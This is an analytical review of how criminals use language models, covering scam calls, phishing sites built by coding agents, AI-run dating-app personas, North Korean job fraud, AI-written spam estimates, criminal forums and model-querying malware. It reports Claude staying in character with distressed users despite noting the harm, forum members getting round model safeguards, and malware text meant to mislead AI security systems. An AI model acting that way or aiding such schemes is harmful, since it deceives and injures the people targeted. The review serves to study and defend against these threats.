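The trial is good evidence that warnings help, but it had no human callers for comparison, so it can't show whether the model did better or worse than an ordinary scammer would. Participants also had nothing to lose by giving away an imaginary company's secrets. Real employees might be more careful, although they might also be busier and less alert than the participants.

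People may not notice that a scam caller's voice is synthetic. In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) played 22 people the opening seconds of 16 scam calls, half read by humans and half by speech software. The listeners correctly identified the speaker as human or AI only 37.5% of the time.

That is worse than chance, which suggests that the recordings actively misled people. Listeners often relied on pauses and filler words, but Bhatti and colleagues had written the same hesitations into the scripts for both kinds of speaker. Most listeners mistook five of the eight human recordings for AI. The study used only two synthetic voices and two human ones, so the result may depend heavily on those particular speakers. It also didn't test whether listeners would do what a caller asked, and someone who believes a caller is human can still hang up.

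### Fake websites

Many scams also need a website, such as a bank's login page or an investment platform. *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (Malloy and Tegawende, 2026) tested whether 40 models would copy one real website from a picture, using five versions of the request. The models worked as coding agents, creating files and running programs with little human help.

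The paper lists results for 37 of the models, and 21 of those produced at least one site that ran without corrections. Close copies came almost entirely from OpenAI's GPT-5 family. Three models in that family scored 92% to 100% for similarity to the original, and a fourth scored 54%. No other model scored above 31%.

The researchers compared the sites pixel by pixel, then set the best copy in the study to 100% and the worst to 0%, so a score of 100% doesn't mean a perfect copy. A page with its logo and login box slightly out of place could score badly and still fool a customer. The researchers didn't test the sites on people. The paper's methods section reports no refusals, but its results section reports two, by Claude Opus 4.5 and Mistral Medium 3.

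Even if a coding agent could copy a website perfectly, it would save many criminals little, because fake sites were already for sale. Phishing services such as LabHost supplied imitation bank pages, and a trafficking survivor told Gressel and colleagues that a replica investment platform, including its source code, cost little more than $200 online. Coding agents are more useful to an attacker who needs a fake page that nobody sells, such as a copy of the login page of the small wholesaler that supplies Brackwell Boilers.

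### What models and people did in real cases

A network of more than 20 dating apps comes closest to an automated romance scam. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a China-based studio advertised the apps as fully human, although Claude ran about three in four profiles. Over two weeks in April 2026, Claude played more than 4,700 characters and sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people, an average of no more than 94 per person.

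The studio earned money from the conversations, because users had to buy credits to keep talking. Anthropic doesn't say how much they spent. The studio didn't need the final stage of a romance-baiting scam, in which a skilled person persuades the victim to make a large investment, and this may be why it could automate so much. In a few of the exchanges Anthropic sampled, users disclosed serious illness or acute distress, and Claude stayed in character even though it had noted the harm in its reasoning.

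In two earlier cases, from Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), people used Claude mainly for writing and advice. In one, a Telegram bot with more than 10,000 monthly users helped romance scammers write to their victims. In the other, North Korean operatives used false identities to get remote jobs at technology companies. The FBI estimates that such schemes earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year for the country's weapons programmes.

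| Case | What the models did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Dating apps | Chatted with users, suggested replies for paid workers and made profile pictures | Set up the apps, and made video calls and followed users on social media to convince them that the profiles were real |
| Telegram bot | Drafted warm, flattering messages in several languages and produced images | Talked to the victims, using the drafts |
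| Job fraud | Wrote CVs and cover letters, suggested interview answers, wrote and explained code, and drafted messages to colleagues | Applied for the jobs, attended the interviews, handed in the work and drew the salaries |

The operatives in the job fraud are paid a salary, so they have to keep the job long after the interview. About 80% of their use of Claude was consistent with already having a job, and only 10% was interview preparation. Most of it was ordinary programming, and employers were apparently satisfied with the results. The fraud is hard to spot from the requests alone, because an honest programmer could ask for the same help.

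Anthropic concludes that these operatives could neither program nor communicate professionally in English without Claude. North Korea used to train such workers for years at elite universities, which limited how many it could deploy, and the company believes that models have removed this limit. Its examples, reconstructed from real activity, include some very basic questions, such as what a colleague meant by the season's first picnic. But a provider sees only what people ask its model, so it can't observe what they could do without it, and operatives who needed less help would have left fewer traces.

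### Does persuasive skill carry over to fraud?

Models can be more persuasive than experts when used for lawful aims. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, models changed people's opinions on political issues more than champion debaters or professional fundraisers did. The fourth is the most relevant to fraud because it involved money.

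In that experiment, 2,888 people received a £1 bonus, had a text conversation, and could then give any part of the bonus to the charity Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 tried to persuade some of them to donate, and one of 18 professional fundraisers tried to persuade others. A control group chatted with a model about something unrelated. Compared with the control group, people gave 6.6 pence more on average after talking to a fundraiser and 21.3 pence more after talking to Claude. The difference of 14.7 pence (95% interval 11.3 to 18.1) is very unlikely to be due to chance.

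Giving away part of a £1 bonus is very different from sending your savings to a stranger. The charity was real and the chat asked for money openly, although the researchers didn't tell people whether they were talking to a human or a model. A fraudster has to overcome suspicions that a well-known charity doesn't arouse, and keep the victim believing a false story as the sums grow. The participants had also agreed to a conversation, and most spent only about ten minutes on it.

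One finding from the political experiments suggests that models' persuasive skill could transfer to scams, because lying may not make them much less persuasive. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and when more of the claims were false, people were barely more likely to feel that their conversation partner had made things up.

However, when Hackenburg and colleagues restricted the models to human speed and length, the models did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Without those restrictions, the models' replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. A scammer posing as a human can't reply that fast at that length, and the agent in the romance-baiting trial had to write short messages and wait before sending them. Those limits would remove the advantage measured in the political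 experiments. The researchers didn't repeat the donation experiment with a slower model, so the model's lead there might have survived the same limits.

Even when limited to human speed, a model that matches a coached champion debater is probably more persuasive than most workers reading from a script. But debating skill may matter little in a romance scam, where the victim responds more to affection and attention than to argument. The week-long trial measured something closer to a romance scam, but with far fewer people and much less experienced human opponents.

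People can also use models to check whether an investment is a scam. *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (Powdthavee, 2026) tested seven models as financial advisers in 3,360 conversations about legitimate, risky and fraudulent investments. The models warned of fraud more consistently than 1,201 members of the public in the same role, and did not warn less when the investor was already keen. However, a victim of romance baiting may never ask for a second opinion, because the scammer has become their investment mentor by the time money comes up.

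## How widely do criminals use language models?

Nobody knows what share of criminals use language models, because there is no list of criminals to sample from. Researchers count emails, forum posts and reported attacks instead. In April 2025, models wrote about half of the spam that one security company caught, but only about one in seven of the business email compromise attacks. Members of open criminal forums talked a lot about models up to the end of 2025, but few seemed to be doing anything new with them. Since September 2026, Britain's NCSC has seen "a marked rise" in attacks by people using AI agents, and American agencies have issued similar warnings.

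### Measuring email

The wording of a single email rarely proves that a language model wrote it. To estimate how many emails models write, researchers use detectors, which are programs that look for statistical traces of a model's style. Every detector flags some emails that people wrote and misses some that models wrote. To correct the flagged share for these errors, researchers need some emails whose authorship is certain.

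Hao, Tran and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails*, studied hundreds of thousands of malicious emails that the security company Barracuda had detected between February 2022 and April 2025. People almost certainly wrote the emails that predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so any of those that a detector flags as model-written are false alarms. To measure how many model-written emails a detector catches, the researchers had models write a varied set.

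The correction takes one line of algebra. Let p be the share of emails that models wrote, t the share of those that the detector catches, and f the share of human-written emails that it flags by mistake. The detector then flags a share q of all emails, where q = pt + (1 − p)f. Solving for p gives

p = (q − f)/(t − f)

Suppose a detector flags 40% of a month's emails, with a false-alarm rate of 2% and a detection rate of 80%. The share written by models is then p = (0.40 − 0.02)/(0.80 − 0.02) = 0.487, or about 49%. Out of 10,000 emails, models would have written 4,872, of which the detector would catch 3,897. People would have written the other 5,128, of which it would wrongly flag 103, bringing the total flagged to 4,000.

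How much the detector's errors matter depends on how many emails it flags. The table gives the corrected share for some invented error rates.

| Detector | If it flags 40% of emails | If it flags 14% of emails |
|---|---|---|
| 2% false alarms, catches 80% | 49% | 15% |
| 10% false alarms, catches 80% | 43% | 6% |
| 2% false alarms, catches 60% | 66% | 21% |

Hao and colleagues found a steady increase in model-written email after ChatGPT's release with all three detectors they ran. Using the most precise one, they estimated that by April 2025 models were writing at least about 51% of spam and 14% of business email compromise attacks. They call these estimates conservative. A precise detector rarely labels human-written email as model-written, and any model-written email it misses lowers the estimate.

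The estimates could still be too high, because the false-alarm rate comes from 2022 and emails written by people may have come to look more like a model's since then, for instance because spammers copy one another's templates. They could also be too low, because attackers who edit a model's text, or use a model unlike those the researchers tried, are harder to catch. Neither problem is likely to overturn the finding for spam. The 14% figure is less certain, because a few extra false alarms could account for much of it.

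The data also cover only emails that Barracuda detected, mostly sent to recipients in countries where English is widely spoken. If language models help emails get past filters, the data exclude the most successful ones.

The study counts emails rather than senders, so it doesn't show how many criminals use models. One spammer with a model can send millions of messages. The technology news site DIGIT reports that the trend in the study's data rose continually until early 2024, jumped suddenly that March, and has gone up and down since July. A jump within one month might mean that a few large senders changed their software, rather than that thousands of small ones started using models at the same time. Much spam is also just unwanted advertising, so its senders may not be criminals.

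Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) attributes the lower figure for business email compromise to the precision these attacks need, since they typically target one senior person, such as a finance director. A fraudster who sends only a handful of such emails has less use for a tool that can write thousands, although the trials of tailored phishing suggest that models could make it cheap to send thousands of tailored emails too. As of April 2025, few fraudsters seemed to be doing so.

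Senders used the models mostly to polish their emails. The emails that the detectors attributed to models were more formal and had fewer grammatical errors than the others, but they did not convey more urgency. Some were rewordings of the same message. Barracuda compares this to marketers testing several versions of an advertisement, though varied wording also helps emails get past filters that look for identical text. *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds* (Wang, 2025) quotes Wei Hao, the study's lead author, as saying that attackers were improving the quality of their emails "rather than altering attack strategies". In the trials with generic emails, whether a person or a model wrote the email made little difference to the number of clicks, so models could have come to write half of spam without producing many more victims.

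No newer study seems to have calibrated its detector this way. Models have become much cheaper since April 2025, so the shares are probably higher now, but any particular number would be a guess.

### How 51% became "almost all"

The 51% estimate lost its qualifications as it spread. Hao and colleagues estimated that language models had written at least 51% of the spam that one company detected in one month. Barracuda, which had worked on the study, wrote on its blog that a model had probably written most of the emails in "the average junk/spam folder". DIGIT extended this to more than half of "all unsolicited emails". TechRadar then claimed in the headline of *Major spam email warning* that AI generates "almost all of your junk mail", though the article itself gives the figure as 51%.

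The headline is wrong, as anyone who reads the article can see. Barracuda's own generalisation from its customers' email is harder to notice. The company sells email security to organisations, and a private person's junk folder may contain a very different mix of emails.

Other percentages are less reliable. BetaNews' *40 percent of BEC attacks are AI generated* reports a figure from the security company VIPRE that is almost three times Hao and colleagues' 14%. But VIPRE classified 49% of all the spam it detected, about 111 million emails, as business email compromise (BEC). That must include a lot of mass mail, where models are most useful. VIPRE also appears to count emails that a model only partly wrote, since it says that AI had probably created the entire message "in some instances".

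Chen and colleagues quote a figure from KnowBe4, a company that sells anti-phishing training, that 82.6% of phishing emails show signs of AI use. An email can show such signs even if a model didn't write it. For example, a detector that flagged 60% of human-written emails and 95% of model-written ones would flag 82.6% of all emails if models had written about 65% of them.

KnowBe4's number may be right, but once a scholarly review has quoted it, later writers can cite the review, and their readers won't see that the number came from a company with a commercial interest. Hughes and colleagues point out that security companies have a clear incentive to present small experiments by criminals as a major trend.

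### What criminals tell each other

Hughes and colleagues looked for evidence that didn't come from such companies. They selected 97,895 threads from their collection of forum posts. The threads began between 1 November 2022 and 10 December 2025 and contained words such as "GPT", "Claude", "prompt" or "model". Some surely have little to do with AI, since "model" has other meanings and a single matching post was enough to include a whole thread.

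A program sorted the threads into 122 topics, and the researchers identified 11 of these as being about AI. Within those 11, they never saw more than 100 threads a month. That is an undercount, because the program left many threads without a topic, including 44% of those from six boards devoted to AI. The study's conclusions are based mainly on what the researchers read themselves. Two of them analysed 3,203 threads, and one of the two went through more than 20,000 further discussions.

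They compared what they read with two imagined futures. In the "Stand-Alone Complex", named after a Japanese animated series, agents take over the steps of a crime that separate specialists now sell to one another. One person could buy software that does the work of a whole criminal gang and leave it running for income. This would reorganise the criminal economy, and the software's owners would soon compete for the same victims and hijacked computers.

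In the milder future, "Vibercrime", the criminal economy stays as it is. The name comes from vibe coding, which means describing a program in plain language and letting a model write it, with little attention to the code. Skilled criminals work somewhat faster, though they spend some of the time they save checking what the model wrote. Beginners get started more easily and flood the market with unreliable tools they don't understand.

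Hughes and colleagues found traces of both futures but think even "Vibercrime" may overstate what had happened by the end of 2025. Most successful use was in schemes that earn very little per attempt and so relied on automation long before ChatGPT. Forum members used models to fill websites with text to collect advertising money, make social media bots seem more human, and produce e-books for sale. Some used them in romance scams or to imitate sexual conversations with paying customers. A typical scheme brought in a few hundred dollars a week and still took a lot of copying, pasting and editing.

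AI hurt business for some of these people. Those who made money from advertising complained that Google's AI summaries kept visitors away from their sites. Some romance scammers thought they were losing victims to chatbots, because lonely people could now talk to one instead.

The researchers found almost nothing in the more technical trades. They saw no market for agents that would run networks of hijacked computers, and no serious malware for sale with a language model built into it. Members who could already program found chatbots useful, but mainly for looking up error messages instead of searching the web. Many of their success stories came from legitimate jobs and hobbies.

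### "Dark" chatbots and ready-made scripts

The threat the press covered most was chatbots that criminals sold to other criminals. WormGPT, which appeared in 2023, is the best known. Sellers advertised these "dark" chatbots as free of the safeguards that make ordinary chatbots refuse some requests, and often claimed to have trained them on hacking material.

Forum members were keen to get chatbots like WormGPT, preferably for free, but Hughes and colleagues found very little discussion of anyone using one successfully. People posted conversations in which the chatbot discussed crime without refusing, mostly in general terms, and reported that its code needed a lot of expert help to work. WormGPT featured in fewer than 25 threads at any one time.

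After the sellers of one much-publicised dark chatbot took it off the market, people who said they were its developers admitted on a forum that it was just an unrestricted chatbot and complained that the media had misrepresented it. It ran on GPT-J, an open-weight model from 2021 that anyone could download. Hughes and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Lin and colleagues that found only eight underlying systems behind 212 services of this type. They also cite an analysis of 160 forum threads that found very little successful adoption of custom-made criminal chatbots.

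Interest in dark chatbots declined from early 2024, as members turned to getting round the safeguards of mainstream models. This became harder after late 2024, and a method usually worked for a week at most. Open-weight models stayed available, but members found them slower and less capable. Hughes and colleagues, who are generally sceptical of claims about AI, conclude that safeguards hold back beginners, though a determined person can defeat them. The extra trouble and cost spoil many small schemes.

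Beginners also had an easier option in the ready-made scripts that already circulated on the forums, which sellers often gave away once they had lost some of their effect. Other users have tried these scripts and can say whether they work. With a model, beginners have to know what to ask for, and they can't tell which part is broken when the program fails. Several forum members made this point, and experienced ones mocked the attempts that beginners posted. Using a model could also cost more than using an old script, as members kept running into usage limits and looking for cheap accounts.

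There was also a social reason. Many newcomers joined the forums as much for company and status as for knowledge, and a private chatbot conversation offers neither. Some members had come to talk to people, so they were annoyed when others posted chatbot answers.

Controlled trials are needed to measure how much a model can help a beginner who makes a serious effort. Forum posts can't show this, and members may keep quiet about methods that work. Hughes and colleagues argue that if models were producing real gains, somebody would be selling tools or guides based on them, as happened with earlier technologies. This is reasonable, but people may stop discussing a method either because it failed or because it works. The researchers took a decline in threads about dark chatbots as a sign that the product had failed, but suggested that threads about automatically written articles became rarer because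 the method had started to work well and no longer needed discussing. Both interpretations may be right, since the researchers had also read many of the threads, but the thread counts alone aren't enough to tell failure from success.

The study also leaves out the people who might gain most from models, because it covers only forums that anyone can join. It misses state hackers, serious organised crime groups, invitation-only circles and people who communicate only in private. Some of the discussion may have moved to Telegram, Discord and YouTube. The researchers found mostly speculation about using cloned voices and faked video against companies, but they think more professional groups may be doing this out of sight.

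The University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals* sums up the researchers' message to industry as "don't panic yet". The paper itself acknowledges that some innovation could spread suddenly in 2026 and change the situation.

### The warnings of autumn 2026

Software makers released fixes for security flaws at record rates in the summer of 2026, but as late as September nobody had yet observed "a comparable rise in cyberattacks", according to Martin (2026) in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. In August, American agencies warned of AI-written scripts aimed at the industrial controllers that run pumps and similar equipment. Greig (2026) reports in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* that the attackers were still looking for targets and developing their tools.

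Two months later, three NCSC officials wrote that they had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. They said attackers were running agent software, originally designed for penetration testing, on either cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to commercial models, according to *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026). The software tries one known weakness after another on everything a target has connected to the internet. Some victims suffered outages, while others lost control of their systems.

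The officials stressed that the weaknesses were old and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks they had seen. They added that the tools give the typical attacker "no new capability" (quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The change was in how fast, cheaply and persistently people could attack.

The officials gave no count, so the rise could be from 10 attacks to 30 or from 1,000 to 3,000. It may also look larger than it is, because defenders are more likely to notice an agent than a patient human intruder. The officials pointed out that an agent tries everything in quick succession and leaves many traces. The best number in Johnson's article comes from an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike, who said it is tracking dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to agents.

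Companies in Japan must report a leak of personal data within three to five days of discovering it. The table shows reports of leaks through unauthorised access, published by the country's Personal Information Protection Commission in *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* ("Recent trends in leaks of personal data through unauthorised access", 2026).

| 2026 | Reports | Reports per day |
|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 |
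| May | 163 | 5.3 |
| June | 185 | 6.2 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 |
| 1–16 October | 830 | 51.9 |

The daily rate in October was five times September's. Even the spring figures were high compared with the previous fiscal year, for which *Double Trouble* (2026), an article by the staff of Nippon.com, gives a total of 1,256, or about 105 a month.

But the Personal Information Protection Commission notes that when a company has hired a contractor to handle its data, both may report the same event. One attack on a cloud service can therefore produce a report from every customer. *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026), by the news agency Jiji Press, describes an attack on 13 November that affected about 2,200 companies. If each of them filed a report, that attack alone would have produced more reports than the commission received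 between April and mid-October. It happened too late to be in the table, but a smaller attack of the same type could explain much of October's jump.

Jiji Press also gives figures from MM Research Institute, a private firm. Breaches at cloud services for businesses stayed below ten a month until the summer, began to surge in October and reached 52 in November, when the institute counted 237 breaches in all. The commission received more than three times as many reports in half of October. Attacks may have fallen in between, or the institute may be counting each attack only once.

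The commission's figures are good evidence that something changed in October, but weak evidence of what changed. They don't cover AI use, and *Double Trouble* says only that many of the breaches are thought to have involved AI, without saying who thinks so or why. The figures are also provisional, and the table leaves out reports that go through other ministries, such as those from banks and telecoms companies.

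The FBI warned on 5 December that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting government, law enforcement and other critical sectors around the world since at least October, which fits the same dates (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). The bureau did not name the attackers or the American agencies they had targeted. Earlier that week, the US cyber security agency CISA said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools, but it did not give a figure either.

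### Different people, different dates

The forum study and the autumn warnings contradict each other less than they seem to. The forum data end nine months before the rise that the NCSC describes. They also cover people who chat on open forums, many of whom are trying to make money from advertising or small frauds, whereas the agencies hear from organisations that have been hacked. The 832 accounts that Anthropic banned show that some attackers were already using models for more than spam during the period of the forum study.

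The NCSC's account supports Hughes and colleagues' view that criminals adapt more than they invent. In autumn 2026, attackers targeted known weaknesses with software that professionals had built for testing.

Two of the obstacles that forum members complained about seem to have become smaller. In 2025 they could choose between a ready-made script, which worked, and a model, which needed an expert to supervise it. A finished attack tool with a built-in agent gives them both. Forum members had also found open-weight models too weak to replace commercial models, which have safeguards, but the NCSC now calls open-weight models "cheap" and "capable". This brings cybercrime a step closer to the gang in a box, although the tools the NCSC describes cover breaking in, not laundering money or dealing with victims.

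The timing makes the warnings harder to dismiss as publicity. The NCSC says the rise began in September, the FBI says the campaigns it describes began by October, and Japanese companies' reports jumped in October. British and American agencies share intelligence, so their statements are not independent. But the Japanese reports come from companies that are legally required to file them, and fear of AI is unlikely to have made them file five times as many within a few weeks.

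It is still unclear whether more people are attacking or the same people are attacking more often. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) predicts that AI will increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile actors without changing their goals, which would fit existing attackers using AI to work faster. A small number of them could account for a large share of the activity, as happens with spam. Forum threads from 2026 would help answer the question, since beginners tend to ask for help in public when they try a new tool.

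## What malicious code have language models been used to write?

Criminals and state hackers have used language models to write ransomware, password stealers and, in one case, a large toolkit for controlling hacked servers. Most of the finished programs don't use a model, so they run like any other malware. A much smaller number send requests to a model while running on a victim's computer. Russian state hackers have used one such program against Ukraine, but most known examples are experiments. Nobody has a reliable count of either kind, because a finished program rarely shows who or what wrote it.

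Security companies often use the term "AI malware" both for programs written with a language model and for programs that query one as they run, although the two differ in practical ways. An AI company can ban someone who uses its model to write malware, but the ban doesn't affect programs that already exist. If a program queries a model as it runs, the company can disable part of it by closing the account it uses. The author also has less control over such a program. An author can test ordinary code before release because it does the same thing each time, but a model's answers may differ from one victim's computer to the next.

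### Malware written in advance

From at least January 2025, a seller in Britain used criminal forums to offer ransomware that Claude had helped to develop. According to Anthropic, the basic program cost $400, a kit with a control panel for managing victims cost $800, and a tool for hiding programs from antivirus software cost $1,200. The seller said the products were for education and research.

Anthropic concludes that the seller could not have written the encryption or fixed faults without Claude. As with the North Korean job fraud, the company could see what the seller asked for but not what the seller could do alone. It names no buyers or victims, and it judged the ransomware capable by examining the code. The case is therefore better evidence that a beginner can make a product to sell than that the product worked in attacks.

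The same Anthropic report describes a Russian-speaking developer who knew Windows well but left most of the programming to Claude. The developer disguised the malware as popular applications such as Zoom. Within two hours of Claude writing the code, copies appeared on VirusTotal, a website that scans uploaded files with dozens of antivirus programs. Anthropic says this suggests the developer may have been using the malware on victims. The uploads came from three countries, which makes it less likely that the developer uploaded the copies to test whether antivirus programs would catch them, as malware authors sometimes do.

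The most advanced known case of malicious code written with a language model is VoidLink, a toolkit that hides on Linux servers, especially rented cloud servers, and lets an attacker control them. According to Check Point Research's *VoidLink* (2026), the security company's analysts came across it in December 2025 and watched it grow. They later found planning documents for three development teams, with a schedule of more than 30 weeks. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January February 2026* (2026) says the analysts at first thought VoidLink was months of work by a coordinated group.

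The earliest plan was from 27 November, but a test report from 4 December already described a working program with more than 88,000 lines of code, or about 12,600 lines a day. Other files, which the developer had left in an open folder on a server, showed that a model had written the plan, including the three imaginary teams, and then most of the code. Check Point believes that one person directed the work.

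The analysts then gave the recovered plans to a model and had it carry them out step by step. It produced code that resembled VoidLink in structure and content. This supports their account of how the developer worked, but the model started from a finished design, whereas the original developer had to decide what to build, supply a small existing program as a starting point, and test the results. The number of lines is also weak evidence of quality, since models tend to write at length.

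*VoidLink* doesn't describe any victims. Hacker Noob Tips' *VoidLink*, a less reliable secondary account, says that analysts at Talos, the research group of the network company Cisco, have since seen a group called UAT-9921 use the malware against technology and financial firms.

The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that a model probably wrote large amounts of filler code in CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, two programs that suspected Russian state hackers used against Ukrainian organisations. The filler was meant to make the programs look harmless and did none of the damage itself.

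### Malware that queries a model

APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government, used a program called PROMPTSTEAL against Ukraine in June 2025. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025) calls it the first malware Google had seen querying a language model in live operations. PROMPTSTEAL poses as a program for generating images. In the background, it sends fixed requests to Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model hosted by the company Hugging Face. The model returns commands for collecting information about the computer and copying documents. PROMPTSTEAL runs these commands without checking them and sends the results to the attackers.

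Using the model meant that APT28 didn't have to put the commands in the program's file, where a scanner might recognise them. It didn't enable APT28 to steal anything new, because a competent programmer could have written the same commands into the program.

PROMPTFLUX, from the same Google report, attracted attention because its author wanted it to rewrite itself, but it was less advanced in practice. It could send its code to Google's Gemini model and request a new version. However, the author had disabled the function that would install the new version, and other features were incomplete. Google found that PROMPTFLUX could not compromise a device or network.

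The table lists these and later programs.

| Program | Google or Cisco report | What the model does | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROMPTSTEAL | November 2025 | Writes commands for collecting files | Live operations against Ukraine |
| QUIETVAULT | November 2025 | Searches the victim's computer for passwords and keys | Live operations |
| PROMPTFLUX | November 2025 | Rewrites the program | Experiment |
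| HONESTCUE | February 2026 | Writes the part that fetches further malware | Probably an experiment |
| PROMPTSPY | May 2026 | Works out where to tap on an Android phone's screen | Not stated |
| CLOSEDQUORUM | September 2026 | Chooses the next step in stealing passwords and cryptocurrency | None known |

Two of the five entries in Google's November 2025 table are not examples of criminals' malware that queries a language model. FRUITSHELL contains text meant to mislead security systems that use language models, but Google doesn't describe it as querying a model. PromptLock was a university prototype that a security company had mistaken for a real threat, as NYU Tandon's *Google Uncovers Malware Using LLMs to Operate and Evade Detection* explains.

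The later programs rely more on the model. PROMPTSTEAL gets a couple of commands from the model, while PROMPTSPY sends Gemini a description of what is on the phone's screen and carries out the taps and swipes Gemini returns. CLOSEDQUORUM has no built-in way for a person to give it orders, according to TechSpot's *Researchers found malware that uses four different AI chatbots to run itself* (2026).

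Each extra decision a program leaves to a language model is another chance to fail. Suppose a model gets each step right 95% of the time, and one wrong step ruins the attack. A two-step program would then succeed on 90% of computers (0.95²), but a 20-step program would succeed on only 36% (0.95²⁰). Real programs can sometimes recover from errors, and better models make fewer of them. Still, the way errors compound may explain why the one such program APT28 is known to have used relied on its model for so little.

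Securitricks' *Analyzing the Current State of AI Use in Malware* (2026) summarises a study in which Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined two malware programs. One was a data stealer with a feature for connecting to GPT-3.5-Turbo, but the feature didn't work, and the researchers called it "AI theater". The other used a model to judge whether a computer was safe to infect.

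In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote that it had not seen such experiments produce "revolutionary paradigm shifts". It expected more of them.

### Cutting off the model

Malware that depends on someone else's model can lose access to it. Google disabled the accounts and other resources behind PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSPY. PROMPTSTEAL probably used stolen access keys, which stop working once the owner notices and cancels them. The provider can also read the malware's requests and learn what it is doing.

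Ordinary malware often relies on an outside server too, which police or hosting companies can shut down. Attackers usually control that server and can replace it, but they can't control Gemini.

Malware authors have responded to this weakness. PROMPTSPY's operators can send it new access keys after Google blocks the old ones. CLOSEDQUORUM consults four models, DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Gemini, and keeps working if one is unavailable. QUIETVAULT uses AI tools that the victim has already installed, so there may be no attacker's account to close. Models can't be relied on to refuse malware's requests either. Google notes that HONESTCUE's request would probably look harmless to anyone who didn't know that malware had sent it.

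None of these measures removes the dependence entirely. Four companies can block CLOSEDQUORUM almost as easily as one, once they know about it. Finding out about it is harder, particularly if the malware infects only a few computers.

Attackers may also have less reason to make their malware connect to a model now that they can run an agent on their own computers. The agent reads what comes back from the victim's network and sends ordinary commands. An antivirus program on the victim's computer would find no trace of a model, though the provider of the agent's model could still block its access. CyberInsider reports that Google's September 2026 edition was largely about such agents.

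### How to tell that a model wrote a program

Analysts mostly infer a model's involvement from style. In *What AI-generated malware looks like under the microscope*, Zorz (2026) interviews Lindsay Kaye, who leads threat intelligence at HUMAN Security. Kaye looks for an explanatory comment on every function, status messages with uniform structure and good spelling, and emoji. Human malware authors seldom document their work so neatly.

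The security company Arctic Wolf found more specific traces in files it collected between February 2025 and February 2026. Some had names beginning with "deepseek", apparently because no one had renamed them after getting them from the chatbot made by the Chinese company DeepSeek. Others contained the numbered citation markers that the chatbot adds when it searches the web. A person would have no reason to type these markers in the middle of a program, so they are much stronger evidence that a chatbot wrote the code than neat comments, which careful human programmers also write.

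Google relied on a mixture of such signs in May 2026, when it said with "high confidence" that a model had helped criminals find and exploit a previously unknown flaw in a popular administration tool. The program that exploited the flaw had textbook formatting, tutorial-style comments and a made-up severity score. Google also argued that the flaw, a mistaken assumption in the software's logic, was a type that models are good at finding. These signs make a model's help likely, but they are stronger evidence that a model wrote the program than that it found the flaw, since a person could have found the flaw and then had a model write the program.

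Most of these traces disappear when a programmer compiles the code, which translates it from readable text into processor instructions and discards the comments. Many authors also deliberately scramble their code, which makes its style even harder to judge. Kaye adds that malware has long contained example code from the internet, and that an analyst can't easily tell whether the author copied it by hand or got it from a model.

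A lack of visible traces is weak evidence that malware was written without a language model. Check Point's analysts had a compiled copy of VoidLink and still thought a team had written it, until they found the developer's files. Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) says that a model's involvement is often invisible in the finished program. Analysts who rely on style are most likely to catch careless authors who release their code as readable text, and they probably miss many skilled ones. If so, the known examples will look more amateurish than model-written malware as a whole.

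A shared coding style also makes it harder to tell attackers apart. Analysts used to recognise a group partly by its programming habits, but Arctic Wolf points out that a state hacker and a petty criminal who use the same model may produce code in the same style.

### Why the counts disagree

Published counts of "AI malware" range from about nine to more than 22,000.

| Who counted | What they counted | Number |
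|---|---|---|
| Arctic Wolf | Files with traces of a model's style or a connection to one | 22,331 |
| Unit 42 | Samples with any link to AI, including the name | 405 |
| Unit 42 | Those of the 405 that appeared on customers' computers | 12 |
| Cisco Talos | Named families of malware that use a model | About 9 |

Arctic Wolf counted files in malware collections that matched automatic search rules. Its count doesn't measure the share of malware that models write. As with the email detectors, false alarms matter most when that share is low. If models wrote 1% of a million files, a rule that caught 30% of the model-written files and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would flag 3,000 files correctly and 9,900 by mistake.

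Some of Arctic Wolf's rules looked specifically for traces of DeepSeek, which may partly explain why the company found so much DeepSeek code. A model that leaves fewer traces could be just as popular with malware authors.

About 8% of the files, or roughly 1,800, seemed able to query a model as they ran. Cisco's researchers had found only about nine named families, some of them research prototypes, and then used a new search tool to find about 20 more samples. One family can account for many files, and a file may contain code for querying a model but make no real use of it. Arctic Wolf says much of the use it saw was primitive, such as using a model to generate names or write messages.

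Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) suggests that large counts of AI-linked malware overstate how much of it is used in attacks. The researchers gathered 405 samples that others had linked to AI and checked whether any had appeared on computers that Palo Alto Networks protects. Only 12 (3%) had. The rest were mostly research code, files that companies had uploaded to test their own defences, and ordinary malware with an AI product's name on it.

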